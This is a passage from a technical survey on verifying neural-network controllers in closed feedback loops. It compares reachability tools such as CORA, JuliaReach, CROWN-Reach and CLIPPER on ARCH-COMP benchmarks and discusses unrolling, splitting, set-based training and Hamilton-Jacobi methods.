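For the docking benchmark in the 2026 competition, CORA's developers write in the report by Sasaki and colleagues that the simulations seem stable but "the reachable set explodes over time". Their plot of one position coordinate, which starts between 70 and 106, has an axis running from −50 to 200. At its highest initial velocity of 0.28, the spacecraft would drift only about 11 along that coordinate in the 40 seconds the proof must cover.

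The organisers, as noted earlier, blame the nonlinear specification instead. It requires the spacecraft's speed to stay below a limit that depends on its distance d from the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054d.

This can't fully explain CORA's result. A reachability tool computes the set of states from the plant, the controller and the initial set, and only then compares it with the specification, so a linear speed limit would not have stopped the set from growing.

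The benchmark's specification leaves very little room for error. At the nearest corner of the initial set, both position coordinates are 70, so the distance is 99 and the speed limit is 0.403. If both velocity components are 0.28, the speed is 0.396. The margin is therefore 0.007, less than 2% of the limit, before the spacecraft has moved. An overestimate of about 0.005 in each velocity component would eliminate this margin. Since the spacecraft has a mass of 12 kg and the control step lasts 1 s, an overestimate of about 0.06 newtons in each thrust command could do so in a single step.

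The initial margin may also help explain JuliaReach's partial success. Its developers say that the tool was not precise enough for the full initial set, and they halved the velocity range to ±0.14. This halves the width of the set in two dimensions, which should reduce the errors, but it also makes the initial margin about 28 times larger, raising it from 0.007 to 0.205. The larger margin may matter more than the smaller errors.

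Both explanations are probably partly right. The tight limit makes the property hard to prove even for a tool with modest errors, and something else makes CORA's errors large. Curvature in the plant isn't the cause, because the equations of motion are linear. That leaves the enclosure of the controller, which has 512 hyperbolic tangent neurons and a wide range of inputs, and the loss of correlation when its commands feed back into the motion. This is an inference, because the report doesn't break the growth down by source. In the discrete-time tests by Akinwande and colleagues, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and CLIPPER also all failed to prove the docking property.

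### CartPole and its 500 steps

Sasaki and colleagues offer CartPole's high control frequency as a possible reason why most tools fail on it, not as a measured effect.

In the benchmark, the cart's position and the pole's angle start within ±0.1 and must stay within ±0.001 from 8 s onwards. The computed set therefore has to shrink a hundredfold in 400 steps, an average of 1.15% per step. As an illustration, if the real loop shrank every deviation by 2% per step, the true range after 400 steps would be about ±0.00003, far inside the target. But if the tool overestimated the width by 1% at each step, it would compute a range of about ±0.0017 and fail to verify the controller.

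Like the plant in the first example, the pole is unstable. Linearising its equation near the upright position shows that, without control, its lean grows by about 11% per control step. The controller has to reverse this growth, so a tool that loses part of the link between lean and command will compute a set that grows.

CORA's proof cuts the initial ranges to 40%, so the position and angle have to shrink by a factor of 40 instead of 100, an average of 0.92% per step. The errors from curvature also fall, because the plant's sines and cosines are closer to straight lines over a narrower range. The proof took 227 seconds and covers 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of the initial set's volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" after 6.5 seconds on what appears to be the same benchmark, which its results list as "Balancing".

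### The reduced quadrotor

The quadrotor's three position coordinates and three velocities each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and its altitude has to settle between 0.94 and 1.06. JuliaReach's proof covers only starting values between −0.004 and 0.004, and its developers again blame insufficient precision. This range is a hundred times narrower in each of the six dimensions, so the proved set has a trillionth of the volume of the full starting set.

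The width threshold would explain this result. JuliaReach used a first-order expansion in the state for this benchmark, so its remainders should fall with the square of the set's width. A set a hundred times narrower would have remainders ten thousand times smaller. The quadrotor's equations contain many products of velocities with sines and cosines, which produce such remainders.

However, a constant growth factor with no threshold would also produce this result. The final altitude may vary by at most 0.06 in either direction. Starting from ±0.4, the computed range has to shrink to about a seventh of its width to stay within that limit. Starting from ±0.004, it may grow fifteenfold over the 50 steps, or by more than 5% per step. The smaller proof therefore doesn't show that JuliaReach's sets were shrinking, and we can't use it to distinguish curvature from lost correlation.

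A comparison with CORA has the same limitation. CORA verified the full initial set, so the system itself does not force the computed sets to explode. CORA's shared factors for states and commands and its second-order terms for the network would both help it outperform JuliaReach, but the competition results don't show how much each contributes. CORA's method isn't always better, since it failed on the quadrotor in the discrete-time tests of Akinwande and colleagues, as did every other tool that supported the benchmark.

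## Can unrolling the loop or splitting the initial states remove the error?

Engineers can reduce errors that grow from step to step by unrolling the loop or splitting the initial set. Unrolling joins the controller and the plant over many control steps into one computation graph, so the tool can bound a late state directly in terms of the first. Splitting divides the initial set into smaller pieces and proves the property for each. Each method removes errors that the other leaves in place. Unrolling requires a lot of computation when the horizon is long, and splitting does when there are many state variables.

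### Bounding a late state from the first one

CLIPPER, the tool by Akinwande and colleagues, uses concrete reachability by default. This method takes little compute and keeps only a box after each step. At every step, CLIPPER computes a lower and an upper bound on each state variable. For the quadrotor, that makes 24 bounds per step and 1,200 over the 50 steps, and computing each bound involves only one copy of the controller and the plant.

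Symbolic reachability bounds the state at step t with linear functions of the initial state and every disturbance since. The unicycle's speed disturbance takes a new value at each step, so after 50 steps the bounds depend on four initial values and 50 disturbances. The tool converts these bounds into ranges only when it checks the property.

For the square that turns by 45 degrees per step, boxing the set after every step made it 1,024 times too wide after 20 steps. A symbolic bound multiplies the 20 rotations together and boxes only the final result, which in this case is exact. A mixed scheme that boxes the set after every fifth step widens it by a factor of √2 four times, so the final box is 4 times too wide. *OVERT* (2021) uses such a mixture, called hybrid-symbolic reachability, to keep the sets tight and the computation tractable.

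Unrolling doesn't help with every kind of error, though. Take the strongly controlled plant from the previous section, with a = 2.9 and k = 2.4. The real loop halves x at each step, but the best linear bounds widen the set by a factor of 1.2. Unroll two steps, and let w₁ be the half-width of the computed range of x₁. The upper bound on the second state has the form

x₂ ≤ s·x₁ + 1.2w₁

where the tool may choose any s from −0.7 to 1.7. The best choice is s = 0, which gives 1.2w₁. Since w₁ is itself 1.2 times the initial half-width, the result is 1.44 times the initial half-width, exactly what the step-by-step method gives. The gap between each ReLU and its upper line depends only on the range of x₁, and knowing how x₁ depends on the initial state doesn't shrink it.

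This exposes a general weakness of symbolic bounds. The lines that bound each neuron and plant term still depend on ranges, which CLIPPER gets from a single concrete pass over the whole horizon. If the boxes in that pass are very wide by step 30, the lines for step 30 are loose too, and the symbolic bound built from them keeps much of the error.

### What a long unrolling costs

The tool can avoid loose ranges by computing each of them symbolically as well, but this makes the work grow faster than the horizon. A backward pass from step t has to cross t copies of the controller and the plant. If the tool starts such a pass from every step, the number of copies it crosses is

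1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2.

For the quadrotor's 50 steps, this count is 1,275, compared with 50 for concrete reachability. Doubling the horizon to 100 steps roughly quadruples the count to 5,050. For CartPole's 500 steps, it would be 125,250.

Each copy of the quadrotor's controller has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons, so the unrolled graph's 50 copies contain 192 × 50 = 9,600 activations in 150 successive hidden layers. The graph also contains the plant. Eleven of the quadrotor's twelve equations of motion have nonlinear terms, so even one enclosure per equation at each step adds 550 nonlinear nodes. Their outputs feed every later copy of the controller.

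The 9,600 activations are few by the standards of image classifiers. The depth is harder to handle, because the range of each neuron in the last copy depends on all 49 previous steps.

Akinwande and colleagues reduce computation by using symbolic reachability sparingly. CLIPPER runs the concrete method first and checks the property at each step. If the check fails at a step, it runs a symbolic pass to tighten the set at that step only. This avoids running symbolic passes from all 50 steps, but it relies on the concrete pass for the ranges.

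### Exact encodings and their forerunners

The mixed-integer encodings described earlier keep the network exact, with one binary variable z for each unstable ReLU. If the neuron's input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then the output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uz, y ≤ x − l(1 − z).

With z = 1 these inequalities force y = x, and with z = 0 they force y = 0.

OVERT extended this approach to nonlinear plants. Where a function of one variable is convex, OVERT bounds it from above with chords and from below with tangents, placing the breakpoints to minimize the area between the lines and the curve. The controller is already piecewise linear, so the whole loop becomes a set of piecewise-linear relations. The tool unrolls these in time and passes them to a mixed-integer solver. If the solver finds no counterexample in this overapproximation, the original discrete-time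 system has none either.

OvertPoly, the tool described in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, extends the idea to functions of several variables. It divides a grid of points into simplices (triangles in two dimensions and their equivalents in higher ones) and stores a lower and an upper value at each grid point. In tests by Akinwande and colleagues, OvertPoly took 12 seconds on the cruise control benchmark, compared with 111 for OVERT. On the unicycle, it took 66 minutes, compared with about four and a half hours for OVERT, but CORA took only 13 seconds. Neither mixed-integer tool could attempt the airplane benchmark, whose controller does use ReLUs, because the encoding for 12 state variables and 6 commands was too large.

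Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, count exactly how such encodings grow. They store reachable sets as hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes with additional factors that can only be −1 or +1 and linear equations that tie the factors together. Each unstable ReLU adds four ordinary factors, one binary factor and three equations to the set. The number of unstable ReLUs depends on the width of the initial set, the size of the network and the number of steps. If a ReLU controller had the quadrotor controller's layout and every neuron were unstable at every step, the set after 50 steps would have 9,600 binary factors, 38,400 ordinary ones and 28,800 equations.

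Zhang and Xu build these sets without first writing out the unrolled network, but the binary factors still accumulate, so they let the user cap the number. The method scores each unstable neuron by the area of the triangle that would replace it, −lu/2, then keeps the neurons with the largest triangles exact and relaxes the rest. Raising the cap never enlarges the computed set, and a cap above the number of unstable neurons makes the set exact. They illustrate this with a recurrent network of ten hidden neurons over five steps. In their setting the plant is also a trained network, so the proof doesn't account for the error between that network and the plant it imitates.

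Another way to shorten the chain is to work from both ends. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) computes forward sets from the initial states and backward sets from the goal or the forbidden states. A backward set from the forbidden states must contain every state that might reach them, so it can safely be too large. A backward set from the goal must contain only states that are certain to reach it, so it can be too small but not too large. The paper presents one algorithm for the first case and three for the second, which trade precision against speed in different ways.

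Working from both ends gives errors fewer steps to build up. If errors widened a set by 5% per step in either direction, 50 forward steps would make it about 11 times as wide, while 25 steps from each end would make each set about 3.4 times as wide. However, running a set backwards through a network is hard. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues report better performance than earlier backward methods, and say that adding backward sets also improves forward analysis. FABRIC uses OvertPoly's plant enclosures and assumes a ReLU controller.

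### Finite and infinite horizons

Complexity theory separates two cases that practical tools treat alike. In the first, the plant moves in discrete steps and its equations are linear or piecewise linear. One step of the plant is then another layer, and T steps of the loop form a single ReLU network with T copies of the controller. A safety property over a fixed horizon is an ordinary open-loop query about that network. The query can be enormous, but a complete verifier will eventually decide it, and the problem is still NP-complete, like open-loop verification.

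Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem can become undecidable even though every part of the loop is piecewise linear. The reason is that a small ReLU network running in a loop can carry out any computer program. A program's memory can take the form of two stacks of bits, and one number q can store a whole stack. Write each bit b as the digit 2b + 1 in base 4, so that q always begins with a 1 or a 3 after the point unless the stack is empty. Three simple operations then do all the work:

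- Reading the top bit: clip 4q − 2 to the range 0 to 1, which takes two ReLUs.
- Adding a bit b to the top: replace q by q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.
- Removing the top bit b: replace q by 4q − 2b − 1.

For example, a stack that holds only the bit 1 has q = 0.75. Then 4q − 2 = 1, so the network reads a 1, and removing it leaves q = 0. A few more neurons keep track of which instruction comes next. Deciding whether such a loop ever reaches a certain state is the same as deciding whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program.

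All the properties in ARCH-COMP have a fixed horizon, the longest being CartPole's 500 steps, so this kind of undecidability can't be why the tools fail on them. Plants with curved dynamics don't fit the piecewise-linear case directly. OVERT encloses their dynamics in piecewise-linear bounds, but a counterexample to the enclosed system may be impossible in the real one. The tool then has to refine the bounds or return "unknown".

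### Splitting the initial set

Splitting works well against errors that grow faster than the set. In the width model from the previous section, a set that started 0.11 wide grew explosively after about ten steps because its width exceeded the threshold of 0.1. If the set is cut in half, each piece starts 0.055 wide, below the threshold, and shrinks. For the strongly controlled plant, splitting the initial range at x = 0 removes the error completely, because neither neuron is unstable in either piece. The next state is exactly x/2, which lies on the same side of zero as x, so both neurons stay stable at every later step.

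Splitting does very little against the wrapping effect, because the growth factor doesn't depend on the width of the set. If the tool divides the rotating square into 100 smaller squares, ten along each side, the box around each piece still grows by a factor of 1,024 over 20 steps and ends up about 100 times as wide as the original square. The tool would have to split each side into 1,024 parts, making about a million pieces, to keep each final box as small as the original square, whereas one symbolic pass removes the error entirely.

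The main drawback of splitting is the number of pieces. Dividing the range of each of n state variables into k parts gives kⁿ pieces. If the error grows with the square of a piece's width, dividing each range into four parts reduces it by a factor of 16. This takes 16 pieces with two state variables, 4,096 with six, and about 17 million with twelve.

In practice, developers split the initial states unevenly and leave some variables whole. The table shows the splits that Sasaki and colleagues report for proofs in the 2026 competition. It omits the navigation task because the number of pieces there depends heavily on how the controller was trained.

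| Benchmark | Tool | Parts per state variable | Pieces | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | JuliaReach | 3 × 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Unicycle | JuliaReach | 3 × 1 × 7 × 1 | 21 | 7 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | CROWN-Reach | 4 × 3 × 1 × 1 | 12 | 3 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | JuliaReach | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 | 240 | 66 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 | 72 | 825 |
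| Double pendulum, less robust controller | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 | 225 | 67 |
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 | 1,024 | 3,466 |

For the unicycle, JuliaReach splits the range of initial headings into seven parts, although that range is only 0.01 wide. The heading enters the plant through a sine and a cosine, and the car drives for 10 seconds, so a small error in direction becomes a large error in position.

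On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach used three times as many pieces as JuliaReach but finished in about a minute instead of 14, so the number of pieces doesn't determine the running time. CROWN-Reach was probably faster partly because it can analyse pieces in parallel.

On the quadrotor, however, splitting was not competitive even with parallel hardware. CROWN-Reach took about a hundred times as long as CORA, whose developers mention no splitting for this benchmark. CROWN-Reach split the ranges of four of the six state variables that vary at the start. Splitting all six into eight parts each would give 262,144 pieces, which would take about ten days at the same rate.

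CROWN-Reach made most of its quadrotor cuts along the three position coordinates. These coordinates don't appear on the right-hand side of the equations of motion, so the quadrotor's position affects its later motion only through the controller's commands. This suggests that the cuts served mainly to tighten the bounds on the controller, though Sasaki and colleagues don't explain the choice.

Image verifiers split neurons to avoid splitting thousands of inputs, but this helps less in a closed loop. Fixing a neuron's sign at step 10 does not fix it at step 11, because the state has changed by then, so the unrolled quadrotor loop would have 9,600 separate activations to split. The plant's nonlinear terms contain no neurons, so neuron splitting cannot be applied to them.

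### Splitting in the middle of the loop

CLIPPER combines both remedies with the branch and bound that works for classifiers. Ordinary bound-propagation software has a fixed list of operations that it can replace with lines, such as a ReLU, a cosine or a product. To bound the unicycle's v cos θ, it would bound the cosine first and then the product. CLIPPER instead makes the whole term a single node, and places one plane below OvertPoly's enclosure of the term and another above it. A plane of any slope is valid if CLIPPER shifts it far enough to clear every grid point, so CLIPPER can optimise the slopes by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ReLUs.

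Bounding s² for s between −1 and 1 shows how much error this adds and how splitting removes the added error. With grid points at −1, 0 and 1, chords give upper values of 1, 0 and 1, and the best tangent-like lower values are 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75. One straight line above and one below must enclose all of these values, so with a slope of zero the band runs from −0.25 to 1, a height of 1.25. If we split at s = 0, both lines on the right half can have a slope of 1. The band there lies between s − 0.25 and s, a height of 0.25, and the left half is its mirror image.

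CLIPPER can make such a split on the state at any step. An open-loop verifier has no equivalent, because its input set exists only at the start. A split at step 15, for example, tightens every plant term that uses the chosen variable at that step and narrows the controller's input. Each piece then needs its own concrete pass over the remaining steps, because the ranges computed for the whole set are wider than necessary for a single piece. If the split falls between two grid points, CLIPPER extends each piece to the nearest grid line, so the pieces overlap slightly. CLIPPER can also split neurons, and it chooses between the two kinds of split by using the gradient of the bound to estimate how much each would improve the result.

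The team tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from nine of the ARCH-COMP systems, leaving out the double pendulum, VerticalCAS and CartPole. CLIPPER succeeded on 10, more than any other tool. To succeed on the eight instances where the property holds, a tool had to prove it. On the other four, where sampled trajectories indicate that the property doesn't hold, a tool only had to finish computing the reachable sets.

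| Tool | Proofs | Sets computed for a false property | Total out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| CORA | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| immrax | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| OvertPoly | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| OVERT | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| CROWN-Reach | 1 | 3 | 4 |

CLIPPER thus leads CORA by one proof and one airplane computation. On attitude control, where CORA failed, CLIPPER took 3.5 seconds. CORA still produced the tightest final set on six instances, compared with two for CLIPPER. CLIPPER improves more on the mixed-integer tools, OvertPoly and OVERT, which could attempt only four instances, mainly because their encodings require ReLU controllers. On those four, CLIPPER was between 3.5 and about 1,000 times faster. It can also handle any activation function for which linear bounds exist.

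These totals aren't comparable with the competition's own results, because the team replaced each plant's continuous motion with forward Euler steps. CROWN-Reach, which decided 21 instances in ARCH-COMP, has no discrete-time mode, so the team had to remove the part of its source code that encloses continuous motion. Discretizing also changes whether some properties hold. Three of the four that fail here, one for the single pendulum and two for versions of TORA, hold in ARCH-COMP. For TORA, forward Euler with a half-second step makes the cart's oscillation grow by about 12% per step, or threefold over ten steps, although the real cart's oscillation stays about the same size.

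One of the six proofs is doubtful for the same reason. The TORA instance with the ReLU controller requires the cart to stay between −2 and 2 for 20 steps, and the paper gives a step length of 1 s. With that step length, forward Euler multiplies the oscillation's amplitude by √2 at every step. Under the printed equations, the cart's position is below −2 after three steps from every allowed starting state, whatever the controller does. Five tools still report a proof, so they probably used a shorter integration step than the paper gives.

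CLIPPER solved every instance except the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft, which the other tools also failed to solve. The paper marks both as inconclusive without distinguishing loose bounds from crashes. CLIPPER was designed to analyze the whole loop at once, but it still failed on the quadrotor, the longest and widest combination in its test set, with 9,600 activations and 550 plant terms.

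Two further experiments measured the parts of the method separately. In the first, the team bounded the unicycle's set at step 15 with CLIPPER's single-node planes, then repeated the calculation with separate bounds on the cosine and the product. The single-node set had 3.3 times the volume, which makes it about a third wider on average in each of the four state variables, but it took 12 seconds to compute instead of 88. CLIPPER thus bounds each term less tightly but runs faster, which leaves more time for splitting.

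The second experiment compared splits at any step with splits of the initial set alone, stopping both at 96 pieces:

| Benchmark | Splits allowed | Final volume | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | initial set only | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 86 |
| Unicycle | any step | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 108 |
| Attitude control | initial set only | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,272 |
| Attitude control | any step | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,619 |

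Splitting inside the loop gave a modest gain. It produced sets with volumes 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller, which makes them about 8% narrower in each dimension, but took 15 to 25% more time.

CLIPPER can also split on neurons, but it did not do so on any benchmark. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, and the first concrete pass found only 7 unstable ones. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that most of the error that matters for the bounds comes from the plant. CLIPPER thus applies the GPU methods of open-loop verification to closed-loop problems, but on these benchmarks it gained nothing from the neuron splits that make those methods so effective on classifiers.

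### Unrolling a controller that sees images

The same paper also covers an emergency braking system whose controller works from images. The plant is almost trivial, with linear equations and two state variables, the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed. An image generator produces the picture the controller sees from the distance and four small noise values that change at every step. Cai, Fan and Bak designed the analysis in 2025. They divided the state space into 10,000 cells, joined several control steps into one network, bounded it with α,β-CROWN, and rounded the result back to cells.

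Longer unrollings proved more cells safe, but the team reported a limit of three steps. The controller runs 20 times per second, so three steps cover 0.15 s of driving. For one version of the controller, the analysis took 374 GPU-hours and left 3,868 cells that the team could neither prove safe nor show by simulation to be unsafe.

CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these cells. A braking-distance argument that uses only the limits on the controller's output, with no analysis of the network, settles 1,105 of them. Concrete reachability settled 44 and symbolic reachability 9, with some overlap among the three methods. The other 2,752 cells remain unsettled, and Akinwande and colleagues expect that they will require splitting on the controller's neurons.

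## How much does the size of the controller itself matter?

The plant was the main source of error in the unicycle benchmark, and the controller probably was in the braking system, but neither case isolates the effect of network size. Measuring that effect requires comparisons that change only the size, or that keep the size fixed and change something else. ARCH-COMP's navigation task is of the second kind.

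### Two controllers of the same size

A robot starts at rest near the point (3, 3) and must be in a square around the origin after 6 s. A square obstacle lies on the straight line between the start and the goal. Sasaki and colleagues provide two controllers for this task, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. Each controller runs every 0.2 s, or 30 times in all. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. The other was trained with a variant that updates the weights using whole sets of states instead of single states. The plant, the initial set and the property are the same for both.

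| Tool | Standard controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with recursive splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result reported | 33 s, 225 pieces |

CORA took about 180 times as long to verify the standard controller as the one trained on sets, and CROWN-Reach took six times as long. The robot's starting position may vary by 0.2 in each direction. CROWN-Reach split this square of starting positions into pieces of 0.04 by 0.04 for the controller trained on sets, but needed pieces of 0.005 by 0.0125 for the standard one. The immrax result again assumes continuous feedback. The discrete-time tests by Akinwande and colleagues showed the same pattern for both CORA and CLIPPER.

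The values of the weights alone can therefore matter more than the number of weights. The quadrotor's controller has twice as many parameters as the standard navigation controller, but CORA verified it in a twelfth of the time.

The two controllers in the comparison may drive the robot along different paths. A controller that passes the obstacle at a greater distance leaves more room for error, regardless of its bounds. Sasaki and colleagues don't separate this effect from the effect on the bounds.

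### What training on sets changes

The method comes from Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It builds on a standard algorithm that trains two networks together. The actor is the controller itself, and the critic estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state. Ordinary training adjusts the actor so that the critic's estimate rises. The set-based version works as follows:

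1. Replace the observed state with a box that contains every state within a distance ε of it.
2. Enclose the actor's outputs over that box in a zonotope, which has a centre and a list of generators, the vectors that give its extent.
3. Send only the centre of this set to the simulated plant, and record the reward and the next state.
4. Update both networks with a loss that rewards accuracy at the centre and penalises the size of the set.

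For the critic, the loss for one example is

½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln d

where c is the centre of the critic's output set, y the target value, d the diameter of the set and η a weight that the user chooses. The logarithm makes each halving of the diameter worth the same, whether the set is large or small. The actor's update has the same two parts. The centre of the action set moves towards actions that the critic rates more highly, and the generators shrink. A controller that ignored its input would have the smallest possible output set but could not steer, so the two parts pull against each other.

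The diameter d is the computed one, so it includes over-approximation as well as the network's true sensitivity. The four small single-input networks below show how much the computed and true diameters can differ. They all compute u = −0.5x for x between −1 and 1, so each one's true outputs span a width of 1.

| Network | Neurons | Unstable neurons | Computed diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 − 0.5 ReLU(x + 5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
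| −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x) | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| the same, with each neuron replaced by ten copies of a tenth the weight | 20 | 20 | 1.5 |
| the second network plus 3 ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x) | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

Here a zonotope encloses each unstable neuron's output as half its input plus 0.25, with a separate error of up to 0.25 in either direction. Ten copies with a tenth of the weight therefore add up to the same error as the original neuron. The outputs of the two extra neurons in the last row cancel exactly, but their errors add up to 1.5 in either direction. The error depends on the total size of the weights on unstable neurons, not on how many there are. A penalty on d, like certified training of classifiers, pushes the weights away from such cancellations and moves the switching points out of the region where the controller operates. It also discourages commands that change steeply with the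 state.

Because growth compounds in a loop, training that reduced the growth factor by 5% per control step would make the computed set less than a quarter as wide after the navigation task's 30 steps. The competition report doesn't give the number of unstable neurons or the steepness of the two controllers, so each mechanism's contribution is unknown.

Wendl and colleagues report verifying their agents for input perturbations up to 9 times as large as with standard reinforcement learning, using several verification tools. CORA might be expected to benefit most, because their group develops it and they train with zonotopes. CROWN-Reach uses a different kind of bound, and its smaller gain on the navigation pair is evidence that the benefit isn't limited to one tool. Adversarial training instead uses individual bad inputs, which Wendl and colleagues argue makes the network robust only to the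 specific attacks used.

The penalty in this method covers one pass through the controller. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, instead penalise the reachable set of the whole loop. Their tool computes the set with differentiable operations, so training can use the gradient of the set's size with respect to the weights. They gradually lengthen the horizon and widen the perturbations, because training on the full problem from the start is unstable. If a second network models the plant, they can train it in the same way. This gets around engineers' inability to train the plant itself, but the guarantee then applies to the learned model.

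### Larger controllers

No two ARCH-COMP benchmarks have the same plant and property but controllers of different sizes. TORA comes closest, but its ReLU controller has a different specification and control period from its two smooth controllers.

Two plants in the competition have controllers with the same layout, three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. CROWN-Reach proved the attitude control property in 3.2 seconds and the quadrotor property in 3,466, about 1,000 times as long. CORA took 5 seconds for attitude control and 33 for the quadrotor. Network size can't explain any of the gap between the two plants. The quadrotor has twice as many state variables and 50 control steps instead of 30, and its uncertain variables start in ranges 80 times as wide. This comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

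Nath and colleagues trained controllers of different sizes to make a vehicle follow a reference path, and found that larger networks reproduced the expert's behaviour better. As the networks grew, the exact reachable set shrank because the vehicle stayed closer to its path, but the computed set grew, which made the larger controllers harder to prove safe. In a more extreme case, the computed set for a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons grew without bound, although the simulated trajectories stayed close together. This is a weaker comparison because that network was a planner, not an enlarged tracking controller.

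Their training loss penalises tracking errors and violations of the state and control limits, but not the size of any computed set. The trend has therefore been shown only for conventionally trained networks. It might arise because nothing in such training stops a large network from using big weights that nearly cancel, as the table of four small networks suggests. It is an open question whether training on sets would remove the trend. Testing this would require set-trained controllers of increasing width on one plant.

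Closed-loop tools already have software that can handle large networks. CROWN-Reach and the method of Nath and colleagues both use auto_LiRPA, which, according to Ladner and colleagues, is also the library underneath α,β-CROWN, the tool that verified VGGNet16. The library can propagate bounds through a network with millions of parameters, but closed-loop verification also needs those bounds to be tight enough to reuse at the next step.

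In the remaining experiments by Nath and colleagues, the controller stays tiny. Each run below covers 100 time steps in a single unrolled graph. In two of them, a second network with three layers of 64 neurons replaces the plant's equations, so the tool has to bound that network as well.

| Plant | State variables | Controller's hidden layers | Hidden neurons over 100 steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
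| Unicycle, equations | 4 | 2 × 8 | 1,600 | 101 |
| Unicycle, learned model | 4 | 2 × 8 | 20,800 | 52 |
| Planar quadcopter, equations | 6 | 2 × 8 | 1,600 | 123 |
| Planar quadcopter, learned model | 6 | 2 × 16 | 22,400 | 60 |
| 3D quadcopter, equations | 12 | 2 × 8 | 1,600 | 2,153 |

The two unicycle runs use the same controller, initial set and disturbances. Replacing the equations with a network multiplied the number of neurons by 13 but halved the time. This is probably because the library handles matrix multiplications and simple activations very efficiently, while the equations contain sines and products that need separate bounds at every step. The planar runs are less comparable, because the one with the learned model starts from a narrower set and divides it into 25 pieces instead of 4.

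The planar and 3D quadcopters are also fairly closely matched. They have the same hidden layers, time step, number of steps and number of pieces, but the 3D version took 17 times as long. Its controller has more inputs, because it reads the errors in all 12 state variables, but most of the added work probably comes from the plant.

### Large networks left out of the proof

Nath and colleagues developed their tiny controllers for networks whose closed-loop behavior nobody can bound. They target generative motion planners, which produce a path from a map, an image or an instruction and often contain millions of parameters. They tested diffusion models, flow matching (a related method), and the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

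The verifier treats the planner's path of 100 points as a fixed list of numbers, so the proof doesn't include the planner. The tracking controller takes as input the differences between the vehicle's state and the next few points, and computes a command that reduces them. This is a local task, so 16 neurons are enough. The verifier bounds the controller and the plant over all 100 steps, for every starting state in a small region and every disturbance up to a given size.

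A proof of this kind covers one path. Since it takes between one and 36 minutes, the vehicle can't verify each new path before following it. Instead, the team verifies a library of paths in advance. When the planner proposes a new path, the vehicle follows the most similar path in the library. The approach gives up some fidelity to the planner, and the team bounds how much. Suppose that the planner proposes a path close enough to the desired one with probability p on each draw, and that all such paths pass verification. Then a library made from C draws contains one with probability at least

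1 − e^(−pC).

With p = 0.1, 30 draws give 95%. This percentage concerns resemblance to the planner, not safety, because every stored path is already safe. The result assumes the plant has no random disturbances.

The planners often propose unsafe paths. Of 126 paths from a diffusion planner, 78.5% were safe when the vehicle executed them directly, and 94.4% were safe when the tracking controller followed them. For the vision-language model, only 16% of 50 trials were safe, even with the tracking controller. The guarantee therefore comes from rejecting paths that fail verification, and it does not cover the large network that proposed them.

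The controller of a taxiing aircraft can also contain a large network that interprets camera images. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) analyses an aircraft that moves at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline for 20 s. A network uses the images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a short formula with two constants turns these estimates into a rate of turn.

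Lin and colleagues ran the image network on a test set of simulated runway images and recorded its errors, instead of bounding the network itself. They set limits that contain a chosen share of these errors, then verified the aircraft against every sequence of errors within the limits. The initial state was safe for limits that cover up to 99.68% of the recorded errors. At 99.7%, the original controller was no longer safe, but controllers with other values of the two constants were. Each calculation took at most 2 seconds.

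The size of the image network has no effect on that time, because the network isn't part of the calculation. The calculation replaces it with an assumption that the errors stay within limits taken from test images, which an unusual image could violate. The verification of the braking system in the previous section avoids this assumption by bounding an image generator and the controller together, though it still assumes that the generator's pictures match what a camera would see.

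### Hamilton-Jacobi verification

Lin and colleagues use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which assigns a number V to every state. It computes V backwards from the end of the horizon instead of pushing a set of states forward in time. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure state, with a negative sign inside the failure set. V(x, t) is the smallest value of l that the worst disturbances and sensing errors can force between time t and the end. If V(x, t) is positive, the system stays safe when it starts from x at time t.

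V satisfies a partial differential equation, which a solver handles on a grid of states. At each grid point, the solver needs to know how fast V can fall under the worst case. This is the minimum of

∇V · f(x, u, d)

where ∇V is the slope of V, d the disturbance and u any command that the controller might give at that state. The network enters only through the range of u.

For a simple controller, such as the taxiing formula, the solver can find the worst command exactly. For a network, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to compute lower and upper bounds on each command at every grid point. Each calculation is a small open-loop problem. It starts from its own box around the grid point, as wide as the sensing error, so a loose bound at one point doesn't widen the network's input range at the next.

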